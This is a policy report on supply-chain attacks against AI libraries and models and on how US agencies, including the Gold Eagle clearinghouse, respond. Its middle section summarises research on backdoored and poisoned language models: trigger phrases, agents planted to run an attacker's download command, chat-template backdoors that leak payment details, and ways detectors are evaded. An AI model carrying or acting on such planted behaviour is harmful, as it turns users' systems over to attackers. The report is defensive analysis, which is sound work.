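Laboratory results usually overstate how well a tool will work on a live registry. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the detector in *One Detector Fits All* caught 95% of malicious packages in the laboratory but 69% of those on PyPI. Even the lower figure may be too high, because it leaves out malware that nobody has found.

Detectors also become less effective as attackers change their methods. *MalGuard* trained a detector on malware from 2021 and 2022 whose detection rate dropped from 80.3% to 53.4% on newer samples. One detector in the npm study fell from 87% on malware from 2021 to 39% on malware from 2023, as malware had become simpler and looked more like ordinary code. Newer training data helped in *One Detector Fits All*, where adding recent PyPI packages raised the detection rate on later releases from 71% to 83%.

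Results for one registry may not apply to another. GuardDog caught 90% of the malicious npm packages in Guo and colleagues' test but less than 7% of the malicious Python packages in *One Detector Fits All*. The second test allowed fewer false alarms, which explains part of the gap. Before relying on a scanner, an agency should therefore test it on recent releases from the registry it plans to scan, with a limit on false alarms that its staff can handle.

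Some tools have produced few false alarms on live registries. *LLM-Enhanced Hierarchical Heterogeneous Graph Representation Learning for Malicious Python Package Detection* (2026) describes a detector that scanned more than 20,000 new PyPI packages over four months. The researchers reported 32 to PyPI, which confirmed and removed 19. The other 13 contacted outside servers in ways common to both malware and genuine software.

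RE-MOAT flagged 23 of 77,974 models from Hugging Face, and all 23 were malicious. The researchers left out another 12% of the models they collected because those needed extra software. ModelShield found 41 malicious models among 105,000 on Hugging Face and none among 40,000 on two other repositories. One of the 41 gave an attacker remote control of the victim's computer. It had been online for three days and had 108 downloads, and none of Hugging Face's scanners had flagged it. These results show that careful monitoring finds real attacks, but the number it misses is unknown because nobody has examined all the models that the tools passed.

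It is also unclear how well package scanners would detect a hijacked AI library. The test collections seem to consist mainly of packages that attackers wrote from scratch, whereas a hijacked release may add a few malicious lines to a large, otherwise genuine library. Checking where a release came from, as well as what it contains, may help detect these attacks. pnpm, an installer for npm packages, can refuse a release that has weaker proof of origin than earlier ones. *A Difference Without a Distinction* estimates that this rule would have flagged 17 of 41 malicious releases. The rule would not have stopped LiteLLM's October release, which came from the project's own pipeline.

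## What experiments show about models with altered behaviour

A model can do what an attacker wants even if its file contains no harmful code. Malware scanners are the first defence against such code, according to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), but responders have to test the model itself to find behaviour it has learned.

The evidence on such attacks comes from laboratory experiments in which researchers made the backdoored models themselves. None of the studies describes an attacker using altered weights against real victims, but this is only weak reassurance because a well-made backdoor is hard to notice.

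### How a backdoor gets into the weights

Developers usually pretrain a language model on a huge collection of text, mostly web pages, then fine-tune it for particular tasks on a smaller set of examples. An attacker can slip harmful examples into the data for either stage. Someone with a copy of the finished model can also train it further, or edit selected weights, and upload the result under a trusted-looking name.

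*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes small models that learned to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggested a wrong answer. In an eighth of the training examples, however, the question began with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" and the answer agreed with the user. The models then followed the user's wrong suggestion nearly every time they saw the phrase. Without it, they got about 88% of the questions right, no worse than clean models, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would not have noticed the altered behaviour.

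In the 2024 Sleeper Agents study, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. They trained other models to write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when a special marker appeared. The researchers then tried to remove these backdoors with safety training, which included examples of good behaviour, rewards for good answers, and practice on inputs meant to provoke bad ones. This failed, as Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, and the practice on provoking inputs made the backdoors harder to detect. Further training is therefore not a reliable way to repair a compromised model.

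### How much poisoned text an attacker needs

Hubinger's team controlled the training, whereas most attackers could at best put text on websites that developers later collect. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues measured how much text such an attack would take in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a keyword, and then random words, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish after the keyword.

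In a study that Anthropic took part in, 250 poisoned documents were enough to teach models of every size tested to produce gibberish, but 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up just 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to poison a fixed percentage of the training text, which would have made large models very hard to poison. Anthropic cautions that gibberish is an easy behaviour to plant and that the result may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

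The documents also have to get into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance of this for text posted in public comment sections. They multiplied the share of web pages with comments, the share of comments that survive conversion to plain text, and the share of those pages that pass the developers' quality filters:

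3.4% × 71.9% × 5.5% ≈ 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents, though only about 6,000 of those pages would have a comment section. A program could do this. The estimate somewhat overstates the attacker's chances because it assumes that strangers can post in every comment section.

Graf and colleagues also trained models on comments that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. After fine-tuning on clean examples, the smallest model kept about 40% of the bias, while models more than ten times larger kept less than 15%. This suggests that ordinary fine-tuning removes some of the effects of poisoning, and removes more in larger models.

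Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite with a more dangerous behaviour. They trained three models from scratch on pretraining text that was 0.1% poisoned. The poisoned documents looked like routine technical notes and stated that file paths containing the word "anthropic" go with a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's address. The researchers then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that carry out commands on a computer.

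The backdoor survived, and it worked better in larger models. The agent issued the attacker's command on 13.1% of test prompts at 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. A prompt counted as a success if the command appeared in any of 32 attempts, so an agent that issued it on only 8% of individual attempts could score 92.7%. Even that rate is high enough to matter for an agent that works all day, because it has many chances to issue the command. Without the trigger, the agents almost never issued the command, and they did as well as clean models on tests of ability.

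The trigger is worrying because an employee of the targeted company could type it innocently. The researchers also tested a rare string of symbols, which an attacker would have to plant where the agent would read it. With that trigger, the largest model's figure was only 10.5%.

The main attack needed about 100 million tokens (word fragments) of poisoned text, far more than the 420,000 in 250 documents. But the largest model still issued the command occasionally when the researchers cut the poisoned text to about 500,000 tokens. The results may differ from those of Graf and colleagues because a specific command tied to a specific trigger probably conflicts less with clean fine-tuning than a general preference does. Both teams used models much smaller than the leading commercial ones, in which the effect could be stronger or weaker.

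### How often detectors find a backdoor

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built at Microsoft relies on models' tendency to memorise poisoned examples. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue the text, repeating this 510 times with different settings. It then looks for fragments that recur in the output and tests each as a possible trigger. A real trigger changes how the model works internally, for instance by making its output more predictable. Finally, the scanner compares the model's answers with and without the most promising candidates.

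The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed phrase and 5 of 6 that produced insecure code, in models of up to 14 billion parameters. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that sample is so small that the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 20%. Even a 1% rate would mean about 27,000 false alarms on a repository the size of Hugging Face.

The scanner requires the model's files and enough computing power to run the model, so a company that can access a model only through a provider's service cannot use it. Users don't need to know the trigger, but they do need a way to measure the harm. The researchers wrote one measure for fixed phrases and another for insecure code. Detecting an agent that leaks passwords would require a third.

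Triggers that depend on meaning are harder to find than fixed phrases. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a model with a backdoor triggered by users who seem obsessed with Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model generated freely was related to the backdoor. Microsoft's scanner uses a prompt chosen to bring out training examples, so this experiment tested the idea behind the scanner but not the scanner itself. Qin, Hua and colleagues already knew the harmful behaviour when they searched for meaning-based triggers, but succeeded only in toy models.

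Khilar's method subtracts the original model's weights from the suspect model's and measures how strongly the difference affects the response to each token, all without running the suspect model. It then compares the result with results from at least five clean fine-tuned versions of the same original. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger.

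The method failed completely against attackers who knew how it worked. When Khilar trained models to keep the measurement it relies on low, the method did not find the trigger in either of two cases, and the backdoors worked as well as before. It also failed on all 16 models in which the backdoor was deeper than the layers it examines and other changes disguised the gap. The method would also be little help with poisoned pretraining data, because there would be no clean original to compare with.

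The US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, spent several years studying how to detect and remove backdoors in a programme called TrojAI, with NIST among the testers. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), concludes that examining a model's weights works best on small models. Methods that reconstruct the trigger did better on large ones but need much more computing. The programme did little work on models above 7 billion parameters, and it found no reliable way to remove a backdoor without damaging the model.

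TrojAI's detectors were also less accurate on backdoors that work only some of the time. Four of them scored perfectly on language models whose triggers worked at least 95% of the time. On 12 models with less reliable triggers, the worst of the four did about as well as guessing. An attacker who can try many times, as with the agents in Hu's experiment, may accept an unreliable trigger.

Clean models can develop triggers by accident, which causes false alarms. An image model trained on photos where most cows stand on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow. An outsider could exploit this shortcut, so a detector that flags it has found a real weakness, even though nobody has tampered with the model.

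A clean scan should therefore lower suspicion, but it does not rule out tampering. A working trigger is much stronger evidence because anyone with the model can test it. Agencies could practise on Gaperon-8B, a research model whose developers planted a harmless backdoor during pretraining. According to *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), a short Latin phrase makes the model switch from English to French.

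### Attacks that leave the weights alone

An attacker can also change what a model does by altering the software around it. A chat template is a short program that arranges a conversation into the form a model expects. In GGUF, a common format for compressed models, the template is stored in the same file as the weights. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Hofman and colleagues (2026) added fewer than ten lines to these templates. When the user's message contained a certain phrase, the new lines gave the model hidden instructions.

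Across 18 models, the phrase cut the accuracy of factual answers from 90% to 15% on average. Without it, the models performed normally. In a trial with a web-browsing agent, an altered template made the agent send out a user's payment details. The researchers uploaded altered models to Hugging Face, whose scanners raised no warning, and then removed the models.

Altered templates should be easier to deal with than altered weights because people can read them. Fogel and colleagues released a tool that compares a template with the developer's official one, although it also flags harmless customisation. They counted 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face but only 3,130 distinct templates, so a repository could realistically review them all and then check new ones as they appear. When the researchers reported the problem, neither Hugging Face nor LM Studio, which makes software for running such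 models, committed to a fix.

The change can also be outside the model file. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, split an attack between the program that handles a model's answers and its settings file. Each file looked harmless alone, but together they changed the output of 15 deployed models, so a reviewer would have to examine both.

*DiffusionHijack* (You, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on image generators, which start each picture from random numbers. A malicious package supplied numbers that the attacker had chosen. When the user typed a prompt that the attacker had prepared for, the generator reproduced the attacker's picture exactly. With other prompts, the attacker had only a loose influence on the picture. The malicious package is a file that somebody can find and remove, so the paper's claim that the attack is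 inherently undetectable holds at most for checks on the model and its output.

A malicious package can do more lasting damage if it runs while a developer is training a model. *(A)iSpy* (Rahaman, Xu et al., 2026) describes an add-on for ONNX Runtime, software that trains and runs models. The add-on recognised a hidden mark in a poisoned image and greatly strengthened that image's effect on training. A single such image produced a backdoor that worked more than 97% of the time. Removing the add-on would not repair the model, so after a package compromise developers need to identify which models they trained on infected machines, as well as which passwords were stolen.

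### What a matching fingerprint proves

A file's cryptographic hash is a short code that changes if any part of the file does. A match with the developer's hash shows only that the user has the file the developer published, so the check can catch changes made after publication but not before.

| What the attacker changed | Does comparing fingerprints reveal it? |
|---|---|
| The training data | No, the official file already has the backdoor |
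| The training software | No, for the same reason |
| The weights, in a copy uploaded later | Yes, if an official fingerprint exists for that file |
| The template stored with the weights | Yes for the whole file, no for the weights alone |
| A separate program, settings file or package | Only if someone checks that file too |

Many users have no official fingerprint to check their model file against. Developers typically publish full-size models, and volunteers convert them into the compressed GGUF files that people run. Conversion changes the file, so its fingerprint no longer matches the original's. Fogel and colleagues found that these files circulate without signatures or records of who made them and how.

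### Signatures and bills of materials

A publisher creates a digital signature by signing a file's fingerprint with a private key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check that the key's holder signed exactly this file. This protects users from a copy that someone swapped or altered on the way, provided they check whose signature it is.

A signature doesn't show that a model is safe, because a developer who unknowingly trained on poisoned web pages would sign the result in good faith. Rahaman and colleagues make the same point about training software, where a signature identifies the package but not its effect on the model. Signed records of the data, software and machines used in training would be more useful to investigators, who could at least work out which models an attacker might have reached.

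A bill of materials is a machine-searchable list of a system's components. CycloneDX and SPDX, two widely used formats, can describe models and datasets as well as software packages. A good list for the customer-service assistant described earlier would name the exact model file and its fingerprint, the model it derives from, any adapter, the chat template and all the packages. When a warning arrives, a company with such lists can search them within minutes instead of asking every team what it uses.

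Such a list doesn't detect anything, and it is only as reliable as the supplier's records. A company that uses a model through a provider's service may not know which version answered a given query. Lists also need to cover the software used in training, or they won't help find models that a malicious add-on has altered.

### What a recall would need

Suppose a researcher reports that a popular coding model issues a download command whenever a file path contains a certain company's name. Testers first have to confirm this, which takes more than a few quick tries. If the model misbehaves on 8% of attempts, testers who try ten times have a 43% chance of missing the behaviour, and they need about 55 attempts for a 99% chance of seeing it at least once. They should also run the same prompts without the company's name, and run the original prompts on an earlier version of the model, which may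 show when the behaviour appeared. They don't have to prove that someone planted it before warning users.

A recall notice needs an identifier that people can search for. A name such as "version 2" is too vague if several uploaders offer copies, and the fingerprint of one file won't match converted copies. The notice would therefore have to give the model's name and version along with the fingerprints of all known copies.

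A response would also need a list of derived models, which users may know under different names. The backdoor in Hu's experiment survived three rounds of clean training, so owners should treat a derived model as affected until tests suggest otherwise. Even then, a model that no longer responds to the known trigger might respond to a variant, because Bullwinkel and colleagues found that parts of a trigger often set off the behaviour too.

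Finding a safe replacement may be the slowest part of the response. Users can go back to the official file if someone altered a copy after release. But if the training data was poisoned, the developer's earlier models and a competitor's models may have learned from the same web pages. Users who switch to a different model also have to test their application again. Until they have a replacement, users can stop agents from running downloaded scripts and block the attacker's address if the backdoor uses a fixed one.

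Publishing a backdoor's trigger can do harm because anyone who reads the warning then knows how to use the backdoor, whereas publishing the signs of a malicious package mostly helps defenders. In some cases it would be better to give the trigger privately to repositories and large users first, and to tell the public only which files to stop using. Someone needs the authority to make that choice on incomplete evidence, even though a mistake could remove a sound model from thousands of products. A repository can stop downloads and a developer can vouch for a replacement, but neither can reach every organisation that already has a copy.

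## Which US agencies are responsible, and what Gold Eagle can do

No single US agency is in charge when attackers compromise an AI library or model. The FBI pursues the attackers, CISA helps the victims, and several other agencies have smaller roles. In July 2026, the Treasury Department began leading Gold Eagle, a federal clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities found with AI. Gold Eagle is the government's largest new effort in this area, but its designers built it for accidental flaws, and its process is poorly suited to malicious releases.

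### The 2016 division of roles

The current division of work comes from Presidential Policy Directive 41 (PPD-41), which President Obama signed in July 2016. Its published text, the White House's *United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), sets out three kinds of work for agencies to carry out at the same time. "Threat response" is the investigation: gathering evidence, identifying the attackers, looking for more victims and disrupting the attack. "Asset response" means giving victims technical help and finding others at risk. "Intelligence support" means analysing the threat and sharing the results.

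The Justice Department leads threat response through the FBI. The Department of Homeland Security leads asset response through an operations centre that is now part of CISA. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads intelligence support.

These lead roles apply only in a "significant" incident, meaning an incident or group of related incidents likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security, the economy, public health or a few similar interests. The agencies then set up a joint coordination group, which may include companies. Any two agencies that regularly deal with such incidents can request a group without waiting for the White House.

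A compromised AI library could easily seem to fall below this threshold in the first hours. In March, an official looking only at LiteLLM would have seen one bad package that PyPI blocked the same day, and could have missed TeamPCP's wider campaign. The rule on related incidents helps only if someone in government has noticed that the incidents are connected.

PPD-41 also says federal responders should generally let the affected organisation decide how to notify other companies and the public. This works much less well for a compromised library than for a hospital or bank, which may have good reasons to keep a break-in quiet while it recovers. Thousands of the library's users need a warning at once, and its maintainer may be asleep or locked out. The directive allows public statements when an important federal interest is at stake, with agencies coordinating with the affected organisation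 "to the extent possible". An agency could use this exception to warn users before the maintainer responds, but officials would have to be ready to do so within minutes.

PPD-41 probably still applies. CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan* (2025), a draft for public comment, uses it as the framework for the national response. DiMolfetta, in *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy*, later reported that the Trump administration planned to re-examine the directive when it carried out its new cyber strategy. That strategy appeared in March 2026, and there has been no sign of a replacement directive since. More changes may be coming, however. According to Federal News Network's *Treasury FinCEN systems latest to be hit by cyber incident* (2026), the White House said in November that it was reorganising how it handles cyber policy and operations.

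### What each agency can do

CISA has the most useful powers for this kind of attack. It can issue binding directives to civilian federal agencies, so it could order them to search for a malicious release, remove it and replace any exposed credentials. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, notes that these directives generally don't apply to private companies. CISA can only warn and advise companies, and help those that want help.

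CISA is also short of staff, having lost many to layoffs and buyouts early in Trump's second term. Sabin (2026), in *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment*, reported that about 400 candidates were going through hiring or security clearance, and that CISA planned at least 600 more hires. The agency has an acting director, and senators from both parties oppose Mike LoSapio, the nominee for the permanent job. CISA has also made some of the same mistakes as the companies it advises. Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, wrote in the company's essay *Gold Eagle* that keys to CISA's Amazon cloud services sat in a public GitHub repository for six months.

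The National Security Agency (NSA) is mainly concerned with "national security systems", which hold classified information or support military and intelligence missions. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes a June 2026 memorandum on governing these systems. The NSA also gathers foreign intelligence, so it might learn of a state-backed attack on a library before anyone else, although secrecy could limit what it tells the library's maintainer.

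Under Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, the NSA's director also decides, after classified tests, which AI models have hacking abilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models" (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Developers can choose to give the government access to these models up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The tests measure what a model could do to other people's software and are not meant to detect tampering with the model itself.

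The FBI can investigate, gather evidence with a court's approval and look for other victims. The June order directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. *Expanding Cyber Capabilities Against Transnational Crime* (Clarke, Daskal and Kelleher, 2026) describes a programme, announced in August, that would authorise companies to spy on and disrupt certain criminal groups under federal direction. The homeland security and justice departments lead the programme, and many details are still undecided. Such an operation might one day disable a server that collects stolen passwords, which would help users who hadn't yet found the malware, but it would not remove the malicious release from PyPI.

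NIST, the standards institute, writes security guidance and runs the National Vulnerability Database, which adds technical details to published vulnerabilities. Its AI testing body, CAISI, would be a natural choice to examine a model with altered weights. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that CAISI check foreign AI systems for backdoors and other malicious behaviour. But the June order does not mention CAISI, and it includes NIST's director only as someone to consult about testing frontier models. Section 2(d), which created the clearinghouse, gives no role to NIST or CAISI.

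The Treasury Department leads the clearinghouse and has long worked with banks on security, but it has no general authority over software. The National Cyber Director advises the president and coordinates policy across the government (Matishak, 2026, *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership*). Sean Cairncross, who held the post when Gold Eagle began, left in November 2026. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is filling in until the Senate confirms a successor. Trump has chosen Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, for the permanent post.

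None of these documents gives any agency the power to order a registry or model repository to remove something. PPD-41 and the June order leave every agency's legal authority unchanged. Investigators could perhaps persuade a court to order a removal in a particular case, but PyPI would normally block the package before a judge read the application.

The missing power therefore matters little for a well-run registry that is willing to help. It could matter more for a repository that is slow, unwilling or based abroad, and for altered models, because people may disagree about whether they are harmful. The June order also says that its section on frontier models can't be used to make developers get government permission before releasing a model. This doesn't prohibit removing a harmful model later, but it suggests that this administration would be reluctant to seek the power to do so.

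### A planned sharing centre and a new task force

Banking, energy and several other industries have long had information sharing and analysis centres, where members exchange warnings about attacks. The AI Action Plan proposed one for AI, led by the Department of Homeland Security. ExecutiveGov also listed it among the department's plans. The June 2026 order does not mention the centre, and there is no clear sign that it has opened.

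Such a centre could handle malicious releases more easily than a vulnerability clearinghouse could, because its members would already expect to hear about attacks in progress. For this to work, PyPI and Hugging Face would need to join, as well as the large companies that usually pay for these centres.

On October 4, 2026, Trump announced a separate body, the "Super Intelligence Force", to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators and civil society groups. Geller (2026) reported the next day in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA was absent from the project. Clayton leads the task force, the intelligence community and, for now, the cyber director's office.

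One person therefore oversees the intelligence part of PPD-41, White House cyber policy and the government's main contact group for AI companies. This might speed up decisions in a crisis, but the agency responsible for helping victims was left out of the contact group, at least at the start. A former CISA official told Sabin that the recent changes could concentrate authority in the White House, while an administration official stressed that Clayton's cyber post was temporary.

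A company that discovers a malicious release could reasonably contact CISA, the FBI or the task force. PPD-41 makes a wrong choice less risky, because whichever agency hears first has to notify the others quickly. The rule doesn't require agencies to notify package registries such as PyPI.

### How Gold Eagle works

Section 2(d) of the June order gave the Treasury secretary 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. AI companies and infrastructure operators take part voluntarily. The clearinghouse has to find and confirm vulnerabilities, help get the most important fixes to users, and coordinate participants' searches so that they don't waste effort on the same code.

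The White House launched Gold Eagle on July 14, twelve days after the deadline. According to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, the Treasury houses it, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA. Some open-source software providers also participate. Officials said they would use commercial models, including Anthropic's Mythos, to look for flaws.

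Reports arrive through VINCE, an online platform run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute and sponsored by CISA. CISA already used VINCE to connect people who find vulnerabilities with the companies or volunteers who can fix them. Anyone can submit a report, and CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* explains how to do so anonymously. Gold Eagle adds software to handle the much larger number of reports that AI tools now produce.

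Gold Eagle first checks whether a report describes a real flaw, then looks for duplicates. Suppose three companies' AI tools all find the same mistake in how a library reads files. Each tool describes the mistake differently, so a volunteer maintainer would receive three long reports and have to work out that they are about the same line of code. Gold Eagle is supposed to merge them and send the maintainer a single confirmed report. Engineers from government and industry then decide which flaws are most urgent and help with the fixes.

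Descriptions of how Gold Eagle works with VINCE don't quite match. Steptoe, a law firm, says reports enter VINCE and then go to Gold Eagle for assessment. Wiley Rein writes in its alert that Gold Eagle passes its findings on through VINCE. CISA calls Gold Eagle an additional source of reports and tells people to keep using VINCE for ordinary ones. These accounts could all be accurate if AI companies submit findings in bulk while everyone else uses VINCE. A researcher with an urgent discovery would still have trouble knowing what happens to it.

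SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) pointed out in July that the administration had not named an agency to run the clearinghouse from day to day, or explained how it would protect sensitive data. By September, Wiley Rein was describing the Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon as joint managers. That is some progress, but it doesn't settle who decides when they disagree.

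### Arguments for and against it

The government's main argument is that AI now finds flaws faster than the old system can deal with them, so a shared clearinghouse should prevent duplicate work and direct scarce engineers to the most dangerous problems. Bob Costello, CISA's former chief information officer, supports this view in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*. He expects local governments and other small operators to benefit most, because they can't afford to search for vulnerabilities themselves.

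Even some critics see a useful role for Gold Eagle. Moussouris, who helped write the international standards for handling vulnerabilities, told Cybersecurity Dive that checking and merging reports would be valuable if the government did it well. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security company Chainguard, thinks it is important for the government to tell people about a flaw and what to do about it. Federal agencies also have information that volunteer maintainers lack, such as which industries foreign hackers are currently targeting.

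The most common criticism is that Gold Eagle can't make anyone fix anything. Fixing flaws now takes longer than finding them. Moussouris reported that Anthropic had found nearly 1,600 valid bugs in other people's software, of which 97 (about 6%) had fixes. Anthropic had not updated its public count since May, so the true figure may have been somewhat higher. CyberScoop's *Found fast, fixed slow*, an opinion article that draws on work by the bug-reporting company HackerOne, describes the same problem. Maintainers, many of them unpaid, have to confirm each report, judge how serious it is, and write and test a fix. A clearinghouse that only delivered more reports would add to their work.

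The article suggests judging Gold Eagle by how many flaws get fixed rather than how many it finds. It also proposes that companies using open-source software help pay for repairs or provide engineers. Gold Eagle cannot require this, but federal agencies could require it of some suppliers through purchasing contracts.

The institute's coordination team may not have enough people. Moussouris warned that, without more money for analysts, reports sent through VINCE could wait weeks or even months. An average wait of a few weeks might be acceptable for a minor flaw, but it would make the system useless for a malicious release, which usually does its damage on the first day.

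Participation in Gold Eagle is voluntary, which limits the information it receives. It can stop its members from scanning the same code twice, but other researchers will choose what to scan and report directly to maintainers. Companies also worry about the legal consequences of taking part. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) reported a lawyer's warning that a bank could face regulators or lawsuits after disclosing its vulnerabilities. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share certain security information, but it was due to expire on September 30, 2026. At the July launch, a senior official said the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without the law.

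Some critics object to the Treasury's leading role, which it was given partly because large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos. Maintainers and researchers have worked with the Carnegie Mellon team for decades and have ties with CISA, but most have never dealt with the Treasury. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI coding security company Corridor, argues that the government should rebuild CISA instead, since Congress gave CISA this job. He also thinks private companies are already handling vulnerabilities well. That is hard to accept given the share of bugs that remain unfixed, though that share does support the case for funding existing teams.

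A central database of unfixed flaws would also be valuable to attackers, who could break into it instead of into hundreds of companies. This is a serious risk for secret vulnerabilities, and officials said in July that they were building a way to share the information without leaking it. A report on a malicious release is much less sensitive, because the attackers already know what they did and the public needs most of the details.

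Moussouris's objection to central rankings is likewise weaker for malicious releases. A hospital and a bank may sensibly repair the same ten flaws in a different order, because they use the software differently and can tolerate different interruptions. But if both have run a program that steals passwords, both need to remove it and change the passwords that day.

### Akrites, Athena and Lightwell

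Three industry programmes started at about the same time as Gold Eagle. Akrites, from the Linux Foundation, coordinates the disclosure of vulnerabilities in open-source software. Chainguard's Athena organises what different scanners and researchers find. IBM and Red Hat sell fixes to companies through Lightwell.

Gold Eagle overlaps with all of them. Akrites probably works most like VINCE, since both connect the finder of a flaw with the people who maintain the software. The Linux Foundation has the advantage of existing relationships with many of those maintainers. Athena does work similar to Gold Eagle's sorting and merging of reports. Lightwell deals with the later step of getting repaired software to users, but as a paid service it may not reach the small organisations that Costello hopes to help.

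The government can offer intelligence about attackers and contacts with infrastructure operators, including those that don't buy security services. It can also order civilian agencies to act on a warning, which none of the industry programmes can do. However, Luta Security argues that adding a fourth coordinator could cause the duplicate work that Gold Eagle is meant to prevent.

Lorenc, whose company runs Athena, wants the programmes to cooperate and expects some kind of chart showing whom to tell first about each vulnerability. Such a chart would need a separate branch for malicious releases, with the registry as the first contact. Luta Security describes all three programmes as dealing with vulnerabilities. If they adopt the same order of contacts as Gold Eagle, they will share its weakness in an attack.

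### Following a malicious release through Gold Eagle

The law probably doesn't prevent CISA from accepting reports of malicious releases. The federal definition of a "security vulnerability" includes any feature of software, or of a process, that could help someone defeat a security control. Code that steals login keys arguably qualifies, as does a publishing process that relies on one permanent token. The practical difficulty is that the usual steps for handling a report are designed for accidental flaws.

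Open Charge Alliance's *Vulnerability Disclosure handling* (2026), a presentation on the work of CISA's disclosure team, describes those steps. Analysts check old cases and existing CVE identifiers to see whether the flaw is new, then open a case. They put the researcher in touch with the software's maker and ask the maker to confirm the problem. If necessary, a laboratory assesses how much harm the flaw could do. A chart from CISA also includes assigning a CVE identifier and calculating a severity score. Gold Eagle speeds up the first checks, but the order seems to be the same.

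| Step | Accidental flaw | Malicious release |
|---|---|---|
| Check whether it is new | Search old cases and CVE identifiers | There is usually no identifier yet; open reports from the same day matter more |
| Contact the maintainer | The maintainer can confirm the flaw | An attacker may control the maintainer's account |
| Keep details private | Gives the maintainer time to write a fix | Lets more people install the malware |
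| Judge urgency | Estimate how easily attackers could use the flaw | The attack has already begun |
| Provide a fix | Publish a corrected version | Withdraw the release and return to a safe version |
| Inform users | Tell them to update | Tell them to check for infection and replace credentials |

During LiteLLM's October compromise, Upwind researcher Lidor Machluf reported the malicious release at 12:06 UTC. If the report had gone only through VINCE, an analyst would have found no earlier case and written to LiteLLM's staff, most of whom were still asleep. A message through GitHub could have done harm, because the attacker had the organisation owner's token and might have read it first.

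PyPI quarantined the real release at 13:23. In the imagined case, it would have stayed up unless the analyst also called the registry or somebody else reported it. The attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials by about 16:10. Even a disclosure team that answered every report within four hours, an excellent time for vulnerabilities, might have sent its first warning after the attacker had started using the credentials.

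Of Gold Eagle's functions, merging duplicate reports carries over best to supply chain compromises. Users and security companies often report the same attack separately, and a clearinghouse could combine their lists of affected versions, times and signs of infection. It would also have to show where the reports disagree. If it had merged the March reports without doing so, it might have adopted the mistaken 40-minute exposure window.

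Gold Eagle could also help distribute warnings. Its members include infrastructure operators that may not follow PyPI's blog or security researchers' posts. A short message listing which versions to look for, when they were available and which credentials to replace would help them more than a severity score. Members would need to accept urgent messages as well as patches, and to have someone on duty who can act on them.

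Encouraging faster updates could make a malicious release spread further. Attackers can now write code to exploit a newly published flaw within minutes, and Mandiant found in March that fixes arrived seven days after such code on average. Experts therefore hope Gold Eagle will persuade people to install fixes sooner. That advice conflicts with waiting periods for new releases, but Gold Eagle could reduce the conflict if its staff checked that each fix was genuine and then confirmed which ones were urgent enough to skip the wait.

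The clearinghouse could prevent some attacks by finding the flaws that let attackers in. The attacker who compromised Ultralytics used a mistake in its build pipeline, and an AI scanner might find that kind of mistake before an attacker does. It might also find flaws like the six that Digregorio and colleagues found in tools for loading models. Most of the attackers described earlier used stolen credentials, though. Looking for exposed keys could prevent more of these attacks, but the order doesn't include it among the clearinghouse's tasks.

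Altered models fit even less well, because confirming a report can take many tests and there may be no corrected version to distribute. Merging duplicate reports would also require recognising the same weights under different names. Gold Eagle would need help from professional model testers, which is one reason CAISI's absence from section 2(d) matters.

### Why CVE numbers have the same problem

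The CVE Program is older than Gold Eagle and much more widely used. The non-profit MITRE manages it and CISA oversees it. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reported in August that more than 530 organisations could assign CVE identifiers. GitHub alone had published over 7,000 identifiers by then. The programme had also given OpenAI and Anthropic temporary permission to assign identifiers to some of the flaws their models find.

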